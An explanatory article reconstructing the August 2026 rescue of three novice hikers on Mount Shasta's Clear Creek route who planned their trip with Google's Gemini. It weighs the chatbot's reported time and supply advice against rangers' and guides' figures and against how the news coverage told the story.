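# The 2026 Mount Shasta rescue and the advice three hikers got from Google's Gemini

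## The mountain, the route and the chatbot

On 31 August 2026, rescuers reached three novice hikers from Roseville, California, who had spent the night stranded on Mount Shasta, a volcano in the north of the state. The hikers told the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office that they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, to plan their route and packing. Gemini had advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required", according to the sheriff's statement in ABC7 Los Angeles' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026).

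### Mount Shasta and the Clear Creek route

Mount Shasta rises to 14,179 feet about fifteen minutes from Interstate 5, and that closeness misleads people about the danger. The mountain has a small staff of climbing rangers, US Forest Service employees who patrol it, advise climbers and take part in rescues. One of them, MacArthur (2025), flatly rejected the idea that the peak is safe because it is near a highway and has a reputation as an easy climb, in *10-03-25 General Conditions & Climbing Information*. The US Forest Service's *Mount Shasta Wilderness Climbing Ranger Report* (2025) estimates that 5,000 to 6,000 people tried for the summit in 2025 and about half reached it. Most climbers start from the south or west. The Clear Creek route, on the east side, is the second most popular and draws people late in the season.

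The route begins at 6,400 feet in old red fir forest, where a trail leads to a group of springs. According to a Mt. Shasta Chamber of Commerce guide, this stretch is two miles long and climbs 2,100 feet. Most parties camp near the springs, and rangers' figures for the elevation there range from 8,300 to 8,600 feet. *Clear Creek* (2020), a note by rangers on the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's website, recommends camping either at 8,500 feet, which has running water but makes summit day longer, or near 10,000 feet, where the sites are dry.

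Rangers usually describe the whole climb as six or six and a half miles one way, with 7,000 feet of elevation gain. The actual gain is nearly 7,800 feet, since the route rises from 6,400 feet to 14,179. A party camped at the springs still has more than four of the six and a half miles to go, and between 5,500 and 5,900 feet to climb.

There is no official trail above the springs. Climbers follow a path worn by earlier climbers, with no signs or markers, which splits into several strands in places once the snow has gone. The ground is mostly loose scree and rock at a low angle. The hardest part, which climbers must also descend, is a short headwall high on the route, above a landmark called Mushroom Rock. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Clear Creek Route via CC Trailhead* (2020) warns of loose rock and "3rd and 4th class scrambling" there, which means that climbers need their hands and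 that a fall at the upper end of that range could be serious.

The rangers call Clear Creek the easiest way up the mountain, which is fair as a description of its technical difficulty. In dry late-season conditions, a climber who stays on the route crosses no glacier and needs neither ice axe nor crampons. *Clear Creek*, the rangers' standing page on the route at the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center, describes the lower three quarters as a moderate hike. The rangers also describe the full climb as long and a test of stamina. They write that strong people can do it in a day but most should allow two or even three. People have died on the route, including two in 2025.

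A beginner who consults several sources can end up confused. The rangers' advisories, including MacArthur's and Falconer's (2025) *07-05-25 General Conditions & Climbing Information*, carry a standing warning that unguided novices should keep off the routes on the north and east sides, because those demand glacier travel and route-finding. Clear Creek is on the east side, but the rangers presumably mean the glacier routes, since the same advisories treat Clear Creek as a reasonable late-season choice. They don't spell out the exception. The chamber of commerce recommends the Clear Creek route to the summit for "more experienced climbers".

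Most of the danger lies to either side of the route, which follows a broad, gentle ridge with the deep, steep Mud Creek Canyon along one edge and the Wintun Glacier beyond the other. Drifting off the path matters less on the way up, because the slopes converge and the climber is still heading for the top. On the way down the slopes spread apart, so a small error in direction near the summit grows with every hundred feet of descent. Some climbers have left the summit area towards the wrong glacier. Others have come most of the way down in poor visibility, missed the trail at the springs and carried on into Mud Creek Canyon. The rangers wrote in 2020 that anyone paying attention should manage the route on a clear day, but darkness reduces visibility about as much as cloud does.

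Late August is also outside the season the rangers recommend, which runs from May to mid-July on the south and west sides, when firm snow covers the loose rock and holds it in place. Once the snow melts, climbers face 7,000 feet of scree, talus (larger broken rock) and boulders, with more rockfall. MacArthur describes the walking as "one step up, two steps back". Clear Creek is better than the other routes in these conditions, and in July 2022 a ranger writing for the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center (2022) called it the lowest-risk way to the summit.

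That ranger also called it hot, dry and dusty, with no water except at the springs. A party that camps there and sets out for the top must carry everything it will drink until it gets back. Earlier in the year, climbers with a stove can melt snow along the way, but they can't count on it on a bare route in late August. The mountain also has about two hours less daylight at the end of August than in late June, and the sun sets at around 7:45 p.m.

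### The noon turnaround

A turnaround time is the hour at which a party heads down whether or not it has reached the summit. The sheriff's office sets it at noon on Mount Shasta so that climbers have enough daylight to hike out. The rangers set it between noon and 1 p.m., with a start between 2 and 5 a.m. They add that clouds often build in the afternoon, and that an early descent leaves time for a rescue to begin before dark if somebody gets hurt or lost.

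A party that leaves the springs at 3 a.m. at the end of August and turns around at noon has nine hours for the ascent and a little under eight hours of daylight for the descent. That is generous for a fit party, but a tired one may need the extra time to climb down the headwall, recover from taking the wrong branch of the path and find the springs.

The rule is useful because it works even if a party's time estimate is wrong. A party may have taken its expected climbing time from a guidebook, a friend or a chatbot. If the figure was too low, the party will still be below the summit at noon, and under the rule it turns back with hours of daylight left. The rule protects only people who know it and obey it. Obeying it is hard when the summit is in view after a day's work, and the rangers' advisories plainly warn against "summit fever".

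### Who carries out a rescue

The sheriff's office leads all search and rescue in Siskiyou County, under a formal agreement with the Forest Service. The climbing rangers do most of the rescuing near and above treeline, with support from sheriff's deputies and volunteer search teams. The ranger crew is small, with five at the start of the 2025 season. The California Highway Patrol flies helicopters from Redding, and its aircraft took part in nine of the twelve incidents that year.

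Helicopter rescues depend on the weather. In *Guardians on the volcano*, written for the Forest Service, Stokesberry (2026) described a rescue in March 2026, after falling rock or ice critically injured a climber in Avalanche Gulch on the south side. Attempts at an air rescue failed because of high wind, so a ground team brought the climber out by snowmobile.

Night also delays rescues. In October 2026 two freezing hikers called the sheriff's office at 10:20 p.m. from 11,000 feet, on a different part of the mountain. Search teams and the Highway Patrol's air unit began searching the next morning and found the pair at about 4 p.m., nearly eighteen hours after the call, according to ABC News' *Hikers rescued from California mountain after being stranded for 36 hours* (2026). The rangers tell climbers not to expect a rescue and to be ready to handle an accident within their own party.

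The rangers would much rather talk to people beforehand. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Stokesberry that much of the work happens before anything goes wrong, in conversations at the trailhead and quick checks with climbers on their way up. On weekends in spring and early summer, the rangers staff a camp at 10,400 feet in Avalanche Gulch. A party on a different route, Clear Creek, at the end of August could easily meet no ranger. Climbers can call the ranger station before they set out, as the rangers invite them to do and the sheriff's office recommends.

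### How a chatbot produces a packing list

Gemini is an interface to a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce written replies to text. Google explains the process in *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024. Google has released several models since then, but the outline still applies. The model learns during training to predict the next word in a passage. In Google's example, "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and". Further training on human ratings then steers the model towards answers people prefer. Google says the model does not literally retrieve the text it was trained on and may answer the same question differently the next time.

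A system like Gemini is well suited to writing packing lists, because people have written a vast number of them and the usual items (headlamp, warm layer, sunscreen) follow one another predictably. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* includes a request for a packing list, for a weekend of fishing and camping, among its sample requests.

Quantities are harder to recommend. The rangers' list of essentials in Falconer's advisory includes "extra food and water" but gives no amount. To give a number, a chatbot must either use a figure typical of similar texts or calculate one from the expected hours on the move. In the second case, an error in the hours leads to a similar error in the water, so a party whose climb takes twice as long as planned needs roughly twice as much water as the chatbot recommended.

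Estimates of climbing time are unreliable. Accounts of how long a climb took come mostly from people who finished it, and only about half of those who start up Mount Shasta do. An estimate based on these accounts will probably fit a strong party better than a novice one. The training text also mixes routes, seasons and starting points, so "eight hours" could refer to a climb from a camp at 10,000 feet or to the much longer climb from the springs.

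Gemini can also draw on Google Search, which helps with recent or local facts. Google acknowledges that Gemini can make errors when it writes the search query, interprets the results, or uses them in its answer. Rangers say that strong climbers can do the Clear Creek route in a day but most people need two or three. An answer that left out only the second half of that advice would still be accurate about the mountain, but it would be bad advice for a beginner.

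Gemini works from the request and the conversation so far, and for signed-in users it may also use past chats and location. These are unlikely to show a party's fitness, experience, pace on scree at 13,000 feet or tolerance of altitude, so the user has to supply those details. Gemini may not even have the number of people or the height of their camp. A chatbot can ask about these things before it answers, and a careful user can volunteer them. Without them, the list it gives is generic. A ranger on the telephone also starts out knowing nothing about the caller, but knows which questions matter on this route.

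Reporters have not named the version of Gemini that the novice party used. In August 2026 the app offered three grades of model: Flash-Lite for speed, Flash for general use, and Pro, the most advanced. The Flash model was 3.6 at the start of the month. *Gemini app gets 3.7 Flash* (Li, 2026) reports that Google replaced it with 3.7 Flash on 13 August, alongside 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro. Users who had not signed in could not switch between models. The party could not have used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists as released on 2 September, two days after the rescue.

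The model's age would have made little difference to the basic geography, since the springs and the canyon have been in the rangers' notes for years, but it could matter for anything recent. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), puts the end of the model's knowledge at March 2026, but at January 2025 for some subjects. If the earlier date applies to mountain conditions, the model would have needed a web search to mention the two deaths on Clear Creek in August and September 2025. With either date, it would have needed one to describe the state of the route in the week of the climb. The card also lists hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) among the known limitations.

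## The climb and the rescue, 29 to 31 August 2026

Nearly everything publicly known about the climb comes from what the three hikers told two agencies once they were safe. The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office posted its account on Facebook, and *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips* (Barmann, 2026) quotes it at length. The Forest Service issued a press release with many more times and elevations, and FOX Weather based *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* on it.

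The sheriff's office wrote only a few lines about the ascent, so the hikers' decisions on the way up are known mainly from the Forest Service. Dispatchers and rangers could record the times of the emergency call and the rescue. The earlier times and elevations presumably come from the memories of three exhausted men, and at least one of those figures looks wrong.

### The ascent

Three novice hikers, young men whom Barmann describes as college students, set out from the Clear Creek Trailhead on Saturday 29 August. They reached the springs at around 8 p.m., according to FOX Weather, about 15 minutes after sunset. ABC News reported that the sheriff's office put their camp at 8,400 feet. They had camped in the zone around the water and springs, where the Forest Service prohibits camping, according to a report by the television station KRCR quoted in American Alpine Institute's *Climbing, Skiing,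 Mountain Rescue and Outdoor News from Here and Abroad* (2026). This did not affect the rescue, but they would probably have learned of the rule by calling the ranger station.

The late arrival mattered more because the party planned to leave at 3 a.m., which gave them seven hours at most to set up camp, eat and sleep before a very long day.

They left at 3 a.m. on Sunday, with daypacks holding enough food and water for an eight-hour climb. Barmann reports that they expected it to take eight or nine hours. The timetable was sensible if they could keep to that pace. The start fell inside the rangers' recommended window, and an eight-hour climb would have put them on the summit at 11 a.m., an hour before the noon turnaround.

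FOX Weather reports that they were at 11,000 feet at around 1 p.m. They had been going for ten hours with supplies meant for eight hours, and had covered less than half of the height between camp and summit. They debated whether to turn back and decided to go on. There is no record of what each of them argued. If they had turned back then, they would have had almost seven hours of daylight to descend 2,600 feet.

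Two hours later they stopped to rest at Mushroom Rock, at about 12,800 feet, and talked to two other groups of climbers. Both groups could see the state the hikers were in, but one told them to go down and the other urged them on. According to the Forest Service, the hikers said they hadn't felt great by then, but they kept climbing. It was mid-afternoon, and the headwall, the hardest part of the route, was still above them. FOX Weather doesn't report whether either group knew when the hikers had started or how much water they had left, so it is hard to judge either group's advice.

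The party reached the top at 7 p.m., sixteen hours after leaving camp and seven hours after the recommended turnaround. The reports agree on the hour, though Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* and Gibson's local radio item, *3 Climbers Rescued After Using AI To Help Summit Mount Shasta*, say "around" 7 p.m. FOX Weather at one point mistakenly mentions a "16-hour descent"; the ascent took sixteen hours. Complex's *Three Novice Hikers Rescued From Mount Shasta After Trusting AI* also gives 7 p.m. but wrongly calls it five hours past noon.

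The times in between are harder to believe. The party's pace, shown below, is based on the Forest Service's figures, as reported by FOX Weather, and the sheriff's elevation for the camp.

| Stretch | Time taken | Height gained | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp to 11,000 feet | 10 hours | 2,600 feet | 260 feet an hour |
| 11,000 feet to Mushroom Rock | 2 hours | 1,800 feet | 900 feet an hour |
| Mushroom Rock to the summit | 4 hours | about 1,380 feet | 345 feet an hour |

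The figure for 1 p.m. is probably wrong, because tired novices don't usually more than triple their pace above 11,000 feet and then slow down again. The party averaged about 360 feet an hour over the whole day. At that speed it would have passed 11,000 feet soon after 10 a.m., been near 12,000 feet at 1 p.m., and reached Mushroom Rock just after 3 p.m., almost exactly when FOX Weather reports that it did. So the hikers debated turning back either higher up than they remembered or earlier in the day. A long halt or a wrong turn in the dark could also explain the slow morning, and FOX Weather does mention slow progress.

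The difference somewhat affects how the decision looks. If the party debated at 1 p.m., it had already broken the noon rule, wherever it was on the mountain. At 10 a.m., it would still have had two hours left, and continuing for a while would have been reasonable. The difference doesn't affect the decision at Mushroom Rock, because by 3 p.m. noon had long passed.

### The descent and the night

The party reached the summit about 45 minutes before sunset, which was at around 7:45 p.m. About an hour into the descent, the hikers called the sheriff's dispatch to ask for directions, according to ABC News. FOX Weather describes a 911 call at the same hour, presumably the same one. Neither outlet reports what the dispatcher told the hikers.

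According to FOX Weather, the hikers called for help partly because the phone they were using for navigation had died. Their backup battery also failed, according to the caption of a FOX Weather video reproduced on the website Gondola. Complex writes that the men's phones died and left them unable to call for help, but they did call at 8 p.m., so either a second phone was still working or the first lasted just long enough to make the call. From then on, the party navigated mostly by sight as it got dark, on the diverging slopes below the summit.

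The two accounts differ on when the party lost the route. The sheriff's office wrote that the hikers called first and "eventually wandered off-route into the Mud Creek Canyon". FOX Weather reported that they had already veered far off route, which was partly why they called. Both could be true if the hikers lost the route high on the mountain, called for help and still ended up in the canyon an hour or two later.

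At roughly 11,500 feet, one of the men lost his footing and injured his knee. He had kept his headlamp in his pack to save its battery. FOX Weather does not say this caused the fall, but walking down loose rock at night without a headlamp on makes a fall more likely.

Reports differ on whether the man was injured before or after the party left the route. ABC News reports that he fell before the group wandered into the canyon. Barmann, FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) and WRGA's *Hikers stranded on Mount Shasta after relying on AI to plan trip* (2026) say he fell afterwards. Complex says he fell about an hour into the descent, before the phone call.

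Complex's order of events is very unlikely, because to fall at 11,500 feet an hour after leaving the summit, the party would have had to descend nearly 2,700 feet in that hour, and it took about five hours to descend 3,200. The later fall fits best, because 11,500 feet is only 500 feet above the spot in the canyon where the party finally stopped, and according to FOX Weather the party was off route long before then. If that is right, the man hurt himself on ground he would not have crossed if the party had kept to the ridge.

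After the fall, the men kept descending until around midnight, when they stopped at about 11,000 feet. Several outlets, including Jefferson Public Radio and FOX 11 Los Angeles, reported that the injury forced the group to spend the night out, which is a little too simple. Gibson's account, that the knee injury slowed them all down, is closer to the sequence FOX Weather reported.

By midnight they had been out of camp for 21 hours. At their pace since the summit, they would have needed another four hours to reach their tents, even on the right route and with healthy knees.

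They stayed in the steep drainage of Mud Creek Canyon. The Forest Service wrote that the party "lacked adequate food, water, warm layers or an emergency bivy" (a light weatherproof bag that a climber can crawl into). They had set out with daypacks, expecting to finish the climb in daylight, and had no shelter with them. Their camp was 2,600 feet below.

### The rescue

Forest Service climbing rangers reached the party at 9:30 on Monday morning, 31 August, thirteen and a half hours after the call for directions. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the men were "exhausted, hungry and thirsty". The rangers treated the injured man.

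The California Highway Patrol then tried twice to winch the party up into a helicopter, but its crew abandoned both attempts because of strong wind. The three men, including the one with the bad knee, instead walked down with the rangers and reached their camp at the springs at around 3 p.m. Volunteers from Siskiyou County Search and Rescue helped them over the last two miles to the trailhead, where the operation ended at about 6:30 p.m.

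The party reached the trailhead nine hours after the rangers arrived. Engadget's *PSA* describes the descent on foot as taking nine hours, but that interval also includes the treatment, the failed hoists and any time spent at the camp, so the walking took less. The party had left camp 39 and a half hours before reaching the trailhead, for an ascent it had planned to complete in eight hours.

Some later reports give the wrong days. KRCR, as quoted by the American Alpine Institute, put the rescue on Sunday, when the party was still climbing. Complex put the camp on 30 August and the rescue on "Sept. 1", which it called a Monday, although 1 September was a Tuesday. *United States* (2026), from the disaster-alert service RSOE EDIS, lists the event under 6 September, nearly a week late. FOX 11 Los Angeles puts the camp on Saturday 29 August, which agrees with the calendar and the agencies.

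### The tools the party used

The hikers planned with Gemini, YouTube and AllTrails, a smartphone app with trail maps. They used Gemini to plan the route and decide what to pack. FOX Weather reports that they used AI to decide which food to bring and how much food and water they would need.

According to Engadget, the party also used AllTrails to navigate on the mountain. When the phone running the app died, they lost their map at once, in the dark. A bad packing list from a chatbot causes trouble more gradually, over a whole day, and a hiker can notice water running low.

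The Forest Service listed YouTube among the party's planning tools but didn't say what they watched, and the other reports give no more detail. A climber's video of the Clear Creek route could have shown them the terrain, but it could also have led them to expect the climb to take about as long as it took the person filming.

It is also unclear where the eight-hour figure came from. Engadget says Gemini told the party the climb would take eight hours, and Complex says it "reportedly" did. The sheriff's office referred only to "their planned 8 hour ascent". FOX Weather says the party used AI to work out supplies for an eight-hour climb, which could mean the hikers supplied the number themselves. If they did, Gemini may have given a fair answer to a question that contained a bad assumption.

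### How the story spread

The sheriff's office called the reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep", citing the hikers' short supplies. It advised hikers to call the Mount Shasta ranger station before a trip and "to never rely solely on AI for your trip planning". It also told them to turn around at noon, check often that they were on the right route and not depend on a phone or GPS device alone.

In a passage that FOX Weather quotes, Forest Service officials asked climbers to use reliable sources of information, back up electronic navigation with something like a paper map, and set a turnaround time and keep to it. They also wanted climbers to carry food and water for "a long day or two" and clothing for an unexpected night out. The passage doesn't mention AI by name, and a reporter could have used it for a story about a dead phone and a missed turnaround.

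Most of the news reports relied on the sheriff's office. Bay Area News Group covered the story by 2 September, and the San Francisco Chronicle interviewed Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger. Barmann drew on both reports on 3 September. CBS News blamed "incorrect AI information" in the headline of *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* (2026), published on 2 September. ABC and Engadget followed on 3 September. By 6 September, WRGA, a radio station in Rome, Georgia, and RSOE EDIS had also carried the story. RSOE EDIS credited the Chicago Tribune, but its wording appears to be TechCrunch's.

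Android Authority's *Hikers found out the hard way why you shouldn't trust AI* (2026), published on 7 September, retells the Chicago Tribune's report but leaves out much of it. It includes Gemini, the short supplies, the 7 p.m. summit and the injured knee. It omits YouTube and AllTrails, the dead phone, the debate about turning back and the conflicting advice at Mushroom Rock. It gets the basic sequence right, but a reader would think that the party had consulted only one source and obeyed it. The reports by ABC News, FOX 11 Los Angeles and WRGA leave out much the same details.

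Other outlets criticised more of Gemini's advice than the sheriff's office, which had faulted only the amounts of food and water. Gibson told local listeners that Gemini had given the party "bad advice about everything". OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) says that Gemini gave "inadequate advice on supplies and route", in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The page is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The hikers had said that they used Gemini for the route, but that doesn't mean the route advice was bad.

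That entry classes the case as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that use of the system led to harm "directly or indirectly". This definition is wide enough to include the case without proof that the party would have got down safely with a better packing list. The label alone is therefore not evidence that AI caused an accident.

News outlets also differed in how they reported the hikers' own assessment. FOX Weather quotes them as saying afterwards, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking." Engadget credits the quotation to the news site SFGate, and Complex attributes it to a single hiker. The hikers were criticising themselves at least as much as the chatbot, but *Hikers Rescued From California's Mount Shasta Blame A.I* (Toole, 2026) reports in its headline that they blame AI for giving them bad advice.

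The official warning also became stricter as it was reported. Barmann's headline says rangers are telling hikers to stop using AI for wilderness trips, but the sheriff's office had warned against relying "solely" on it. Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that AI wasn't totally to blame and that the men had made some bad decisions of their own. In an interview with the television station KPTV, quoted by Complex, Sheriff Jeremiah LaRue worried that chatbots tend to tell people what they would like to hear and make them feel invincible, but he also said that "AI can be a good tool" so long as nobody treats it as the expert.

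ABC News asked Google for comment, but its 3 September report included no reply. Complex reported that, within days of the rescue, Google announced a survival series with Beast Industries, the entertainer Jimmy Donaldson's company, in which teams use Gemini to navigate extreme environments.

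## What Gemini advised and what the climb required

The only evidence of Gemini's advice is the three hikers' memory of it. They told a sheriff's deputy what it had advised about the route and packing, and told Forest Service rangers about one piece of its advice on food, according to Jefferson Public Radio. No report mentions a deputy or ranger reading the conversation.

The sheriff's office reported the hikers' account that Gemini recommended an amount of food and water, and in the same sentence judged that amount "far less" than the group required. It made this judgement after the group had already run short. ABC7 Los Angeles quotes the office as adding "especially when their planned 8 hour ascent became a multi-day ordeal". "Especially" implies that the supplies would have been too small even on schedule, but the office gave no figures to support that.

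None of the news reports includes a transcript, the hikers' prompt or any amounts of food or water, so "far less" could mean one litre of water per person or three.

ABC News, Engadget and Jefferson Public Radio do not report any reply from Google. This is weak evidence about what Gemini advised, because Google could hardly confirm or deny the advice without looking up a user's private conversation. The hikers could more easily show what Gemini told them, if they still have the exchange.

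It is reasonable to believe that Gemini suggested less than the hikers needed, though how much less is unknown. Their account may be unreliable, because they were exhausted and a chatbot is convenient to blame. But the story makes them look foolish, and they criticised their own thinking when they told it. They also remembered Gemini's reason for one recommendation, that fats "take too long to digest", which sounds much more like a chatbot's answer than something three tired men would invent.

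A transcript would also show what Gemini got right, since people retelling a rescue focus on the advice that went wrong. The party camped near water and left at 3 a.m., as local guides do, and either choice could have come from Gemini. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio, "It wasn't terrible information."

### The eight hours

Engadget's claim that Gemini supplied the eight-hour figure has little independent support. TechRadar's *Google Gemini error leaves California climbers stranded* also reports that the chatbot told the men to prepare for an "eight-hour trip to the peak", but it credits the sheriff's office by way of Engadget. The sheriff's office never said whose estimate it was.

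Engadget may have had a better source in SFGate. Gemini is the most likely origin of the eight-hour figure because the men relied on it so heavily, but the trail app or a YouTube video could have given them a climbing time. The evidence firmly supports only that the party planned on eight hours and that Gemini either produced that figure or worked from it.

The eight-hour estimate almost certainly covered only the ascent. The sheriff's office called it an ascent, and TechRadar described it as a trip to the peak. Only Gibson referred to a round trip. He told radio listeners that Gemini had been wrong about how long it takes "to go up the mountain and back", but he gave no figure.

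An eight-hour round trip would also be a very strange plan. Shasta Mountain Guides' itinerary for the route, *Clear Creek Summit Climb*, allows four to five hours for the descent to camp. That would leave three to four hours for the ascent, which would mean climbing more than 1,400 feet an hour. Few people other than mountain runners could keep up that pace at this altitude.

So the planned day was 12 or 13 hours long, with eight hours up and four or five down. FOX Weather reports that the party's food and water were for "an eight-hour climb". If that is literally true, the men had nothing set aside for the descent and would have run short even if everything had gone to plan, but the wording may be loose.

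The party camped at 8,400 feet, 5,779 feet below the summit. An eight-hour ascent from there requires climbing about 720 feet an hour, twice the party's actual average.

Shasta Mountain Guides, a local company, starts its groups from a camp at 8,500 feet between 2 and 3 a.m. and may turn them around as early as 11 a.m. to noon, which allows eight to ten hours for the ascent. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Frequently Asked Questions About Climbing Mount Shasta* gives eight to ten hours for the ascent from Bunny Flat, the trailhead on the south side, and the US Forest Service publishes the same figures. *SNACKS AND MOUNTAIN CLIMBING* (2026), from SWS Mountain Guides, another local company, puts the typical effort at six to eight hours from a high camp at 9,000 to 10,000 feet.

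These climbs start at different heights, so the table converts each to a pace and applies it to the novice party's ascent. The SWS Mountain Guides pace assumes a camp at 9,500 feet, the middle of the company's range.

| Basis | Height gained | Time up | Pace | Time from 8,400 feet at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party's plan | 5,779 feet | 8 hours | 720 feet an hour | 8 hours |
| Shasta Mountain Guides | 5,500 feet | 8 to 10 hours | 550 to 690 feet an hour | 8.4 to 10.5 hours |
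| Mount Shasta Avalanche Center | about 7,000 feet | 8 to 10 hours | 700 to 875 feet an hour | 6.6 to 8.3 hours |
| SWS Mountain Guides | about 4,700 feet | 6 to 8 hours | 585 to 780 feet an hour | 7.4 to 9.9 hours |
| The party's actual climb | 5,779 feet | 16 hours | 360 feet an hour | 16 hours |

By these standards, eight hours was optimistic but ordinary, so Engadget's verdict that Gemini was "very, very wrong" is too harsh about that figure, though fair about the outcome.

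Climbers' accounts support this. In *Mt. Shasta August*, Smith (2025) asked about the route on a climbing forum, and a man who had climbed it the previous August, aged 64, replied that he had left the springs at 5:30 a.m. and returned at 5:30 p.m. If the descent took four or five hours, he went up in seven or eight. Mazamas, a climbing club, allowed for a slower pace on a June trip, with "12+ hours" for the summit day from a camp at 9,500 feet, even though its members had 1,100 feet less to climb than the novice party.

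The official pages gave the climbing time as "8 to 10 hours", and a beginner who looked it up there might well have planned on eight. On the climbing time alone, *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip* (Tangermann, 2026) is therefore wrong that the men could easily have avoided the rescue by following human experts.

The novice party met few of the conditions attached to the published figures. The Avalanche Center's times are for "most people in good physical condition" and for a different route, which the center recommends climbing while it still has good snow cover. On the same page, the center calls the deep ash and scree on Clear Creek "miserable" once the snow has gone.

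The guides' schedule of eight to ten hours has a subtler bias, because it leaves out the slowest novices. Shasta Mountain Guides accepts clients with no mountaineering experience, but its guides turn groups around late in the morning, so clients who would have needed twelve hours never reach the summit. The guided groups also reach camp at about 3 p.m. and have an early dinner, whereas the novice party arrived at 8 p.m.

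Climbers can use the noon turnaround to check any time estimate during the climb. A party that leaves 8,400 feet at 3 a.m. has nine hours, so it must gain about 640 feet an hour to reach the summit by then, and should be near 10,300 feet by 6 a.m. At their average pace, the three hikers would have been below 9,500. If they had known to check, they could have seen by 6 a.m. that the plan had failed, whatever Gemini had told them.

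A higher camp would have helped, but not enough to get the hikers to the summit on time. The climbers' website SummitPost describes 8,400 feet as about as low as any regular camp on the mountain, and many parties sleep at around 9,900 feet. At their average pace, the hikers would have reached the summit from there at around 3 p.m., three hours late.

### How much food and water the climb required

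Unlike the official pages, the local guides specify an amount of water. SWS Mountain Guides' *Mt Shasta Clear Creek* recommends two to three litres per person on summit day, starting from a camp at 8,600 feet. Shasta Mountain Guides' timetable puts that day at 12 to 15 hours, so the recommended amount is roughly 0.2 litres an hour.

That is low compared with a common rule of thumb for hikers, which is half a litre an hour in moderate weather and more in heat. Guided clients can manage on less, probably because they drink plenty at camp before and after, and do much of the climbing before the day warms up. The heat and dust on Clear Creek in late summer are reasons to plan for the higher rate.

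The usual guidance for long endurance exercise is to eat 30 to 60 grams of carbohydrate an hour, or 120 to 240 calories. Eating 200 calories an hour, from any kind of food, falls within that range.

The table below applies these rates to one person to illustrate how needs grow with time. It does not reconstruct what the hikers carried. It assumes the full rate while the party was moving and half the rate for the nine and a half hours between the midnight stop and the rangers' arrival.

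| Hours after leaving camp | Point reached | Water at 0.2 litres an hour | Water at 0.5 litres an hour | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Planned arrival at the summit | 1.6 litres | 4 litres | 1,600 calories |
| 12.5 | Planned return to camp | 2.5 litres | 6.3 litres | 2,500 calories |
| 16 | Actual arrival at the summit | 3.2 litres | 8 litres | 3,200 calories |
| 30.5 | Rangers reach the party | 5.2 litres | 12.9 litres | 5,150 calories |
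| 39.5 | Trailhead | 7 litres | 17.4 litres | 6,950 calories |

The last row overstates how much water anyone would have had to carry, because by then the men had been back to the springs and had been with rescuers for nine hours. The relevant row is the one for 30.5 hours. At the hikers' rule of thumb, each man would have needed nearly 13 kilograms of water, which is more than anyone carries up a mountain in a daypack. A climber can carry enough for a long day with some to spare, but if a dry route is going to take thirty hours, the only practical option is to turn around.

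The two to three litres of water that the guides recommended would not have been enough either. A climber drinking 0.2 litres an hour would have run out between 1 p.m. and 6 p.m., and the party did not reach the summit until 7 p.m. If Gemini recommended three litres, it gave the same advice as a local guiding company, and the men would still have been thirsty when the rangers found them.

This is why the missing quantity matters so much. The sheriff's complaint is compatible with several quite different mistakes.

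Gemini may have recommended too little water even for an eight-hour climb, which by the lowest standard in the table would mean well under a litre and a half per person. The only evidence for this is the word "especially" in the sheriff's statement, and FOX Weather's report that the party had enough for eight hours suggests otherwise.

The amount may instead have been right for eight hours but left no reserve, which fits the reporting best. That would be a fault in a packing list, because climbing times are uncertain and the official advice is always to carry extra. But an ordinary reserve would not have covered this climb. With 50% extra, the supplies would have lasted until 3 p.m., when the party was resting at Mushroom Rock. Double the supplies would have run out on the summit, before the descent began.

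The time and the amount may also have suited a fit party but not this one. In that case, how bad the answer was depends on what the men asked. If they told Gemini that they were novices camping at 8,400 feet and it still suggested eight hours and a light pack, it advised them badly. If they asked only how long the climb takes, the answer was close to the published one, and the mistake was treating it as personal advice. Experiments have shown that people often leave out facts a chatbot needs.

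The most likely explanation is that the estimated climbing time suited fitter people, and the amount of food and water left no margin for error in that estimate. The time estimate caused most of the problems, because someone who packs for a twelve-hour day that lasts twenty-one hours can run short of water, food and daylight from that single mistake.

### Carbohydrates instead of fats

The hikers told Forest Service rangers that Gemini had recommended simple carbohydrates (sugars, which the body absorbs quickly) instead of fats. This is the only specific food advice on record, and it is better than the mocking coverage implies.

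The reason Gemini gave is broadly true. Fat makes the stomach empty more slowly, and muscles can draw energy from carbohydrate faster than from fat. Carbohydrate also yields slightly more energy per litre of oxygen, a small advantage in thin air. Endurance athletes eat it steadily through long events for these reasons, and Gemini's advice would be normal for a marathon runner.

The problem is the advice to eat carbohydrate instead of fat. Fat provides about nine calories a gram and carbohydrate about four, so a climber who avoids fat must carry more weight for the same energy. By the table's figures, sixteen hours of food would weigh about 800 grams as pure carbohydrate and a little over 500 grams as nuts. Fat's slow digestion also matters much less on a day this long, because the body would have absorbed most of the fat in a 3 a.m. breakfast well before the summit. And at a slow, steady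 pace, muscles get much of their energy from fat anyway.

David Cressman, who wrote the food advice for SWS Mountain Guides, recommends a mixture of foods, including trail mix with nuts and chocolate, nut butter, jerky, and bagels with cream cheese. He suggests saving gels, chews and candy for when stamina drops, which is consistent with Gemini's reasoning about quick energy, but he warns against relying on them for the whole day.

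It is uncertain whether Gemini would have done so. The hikers were summarising, and could easily have turned "favour carbohydrates while you climb" into "carbohydrates instead of fats". The advice also makes more sense for eight hours of hard effort than for sixteen hours and a night out, so Gemini may have based it on the same time estimate. Neither agency said that the kind of food contributed to the party's trouble. The men had too little food overall, and more simple carbohydrates would have served them reasonably well.

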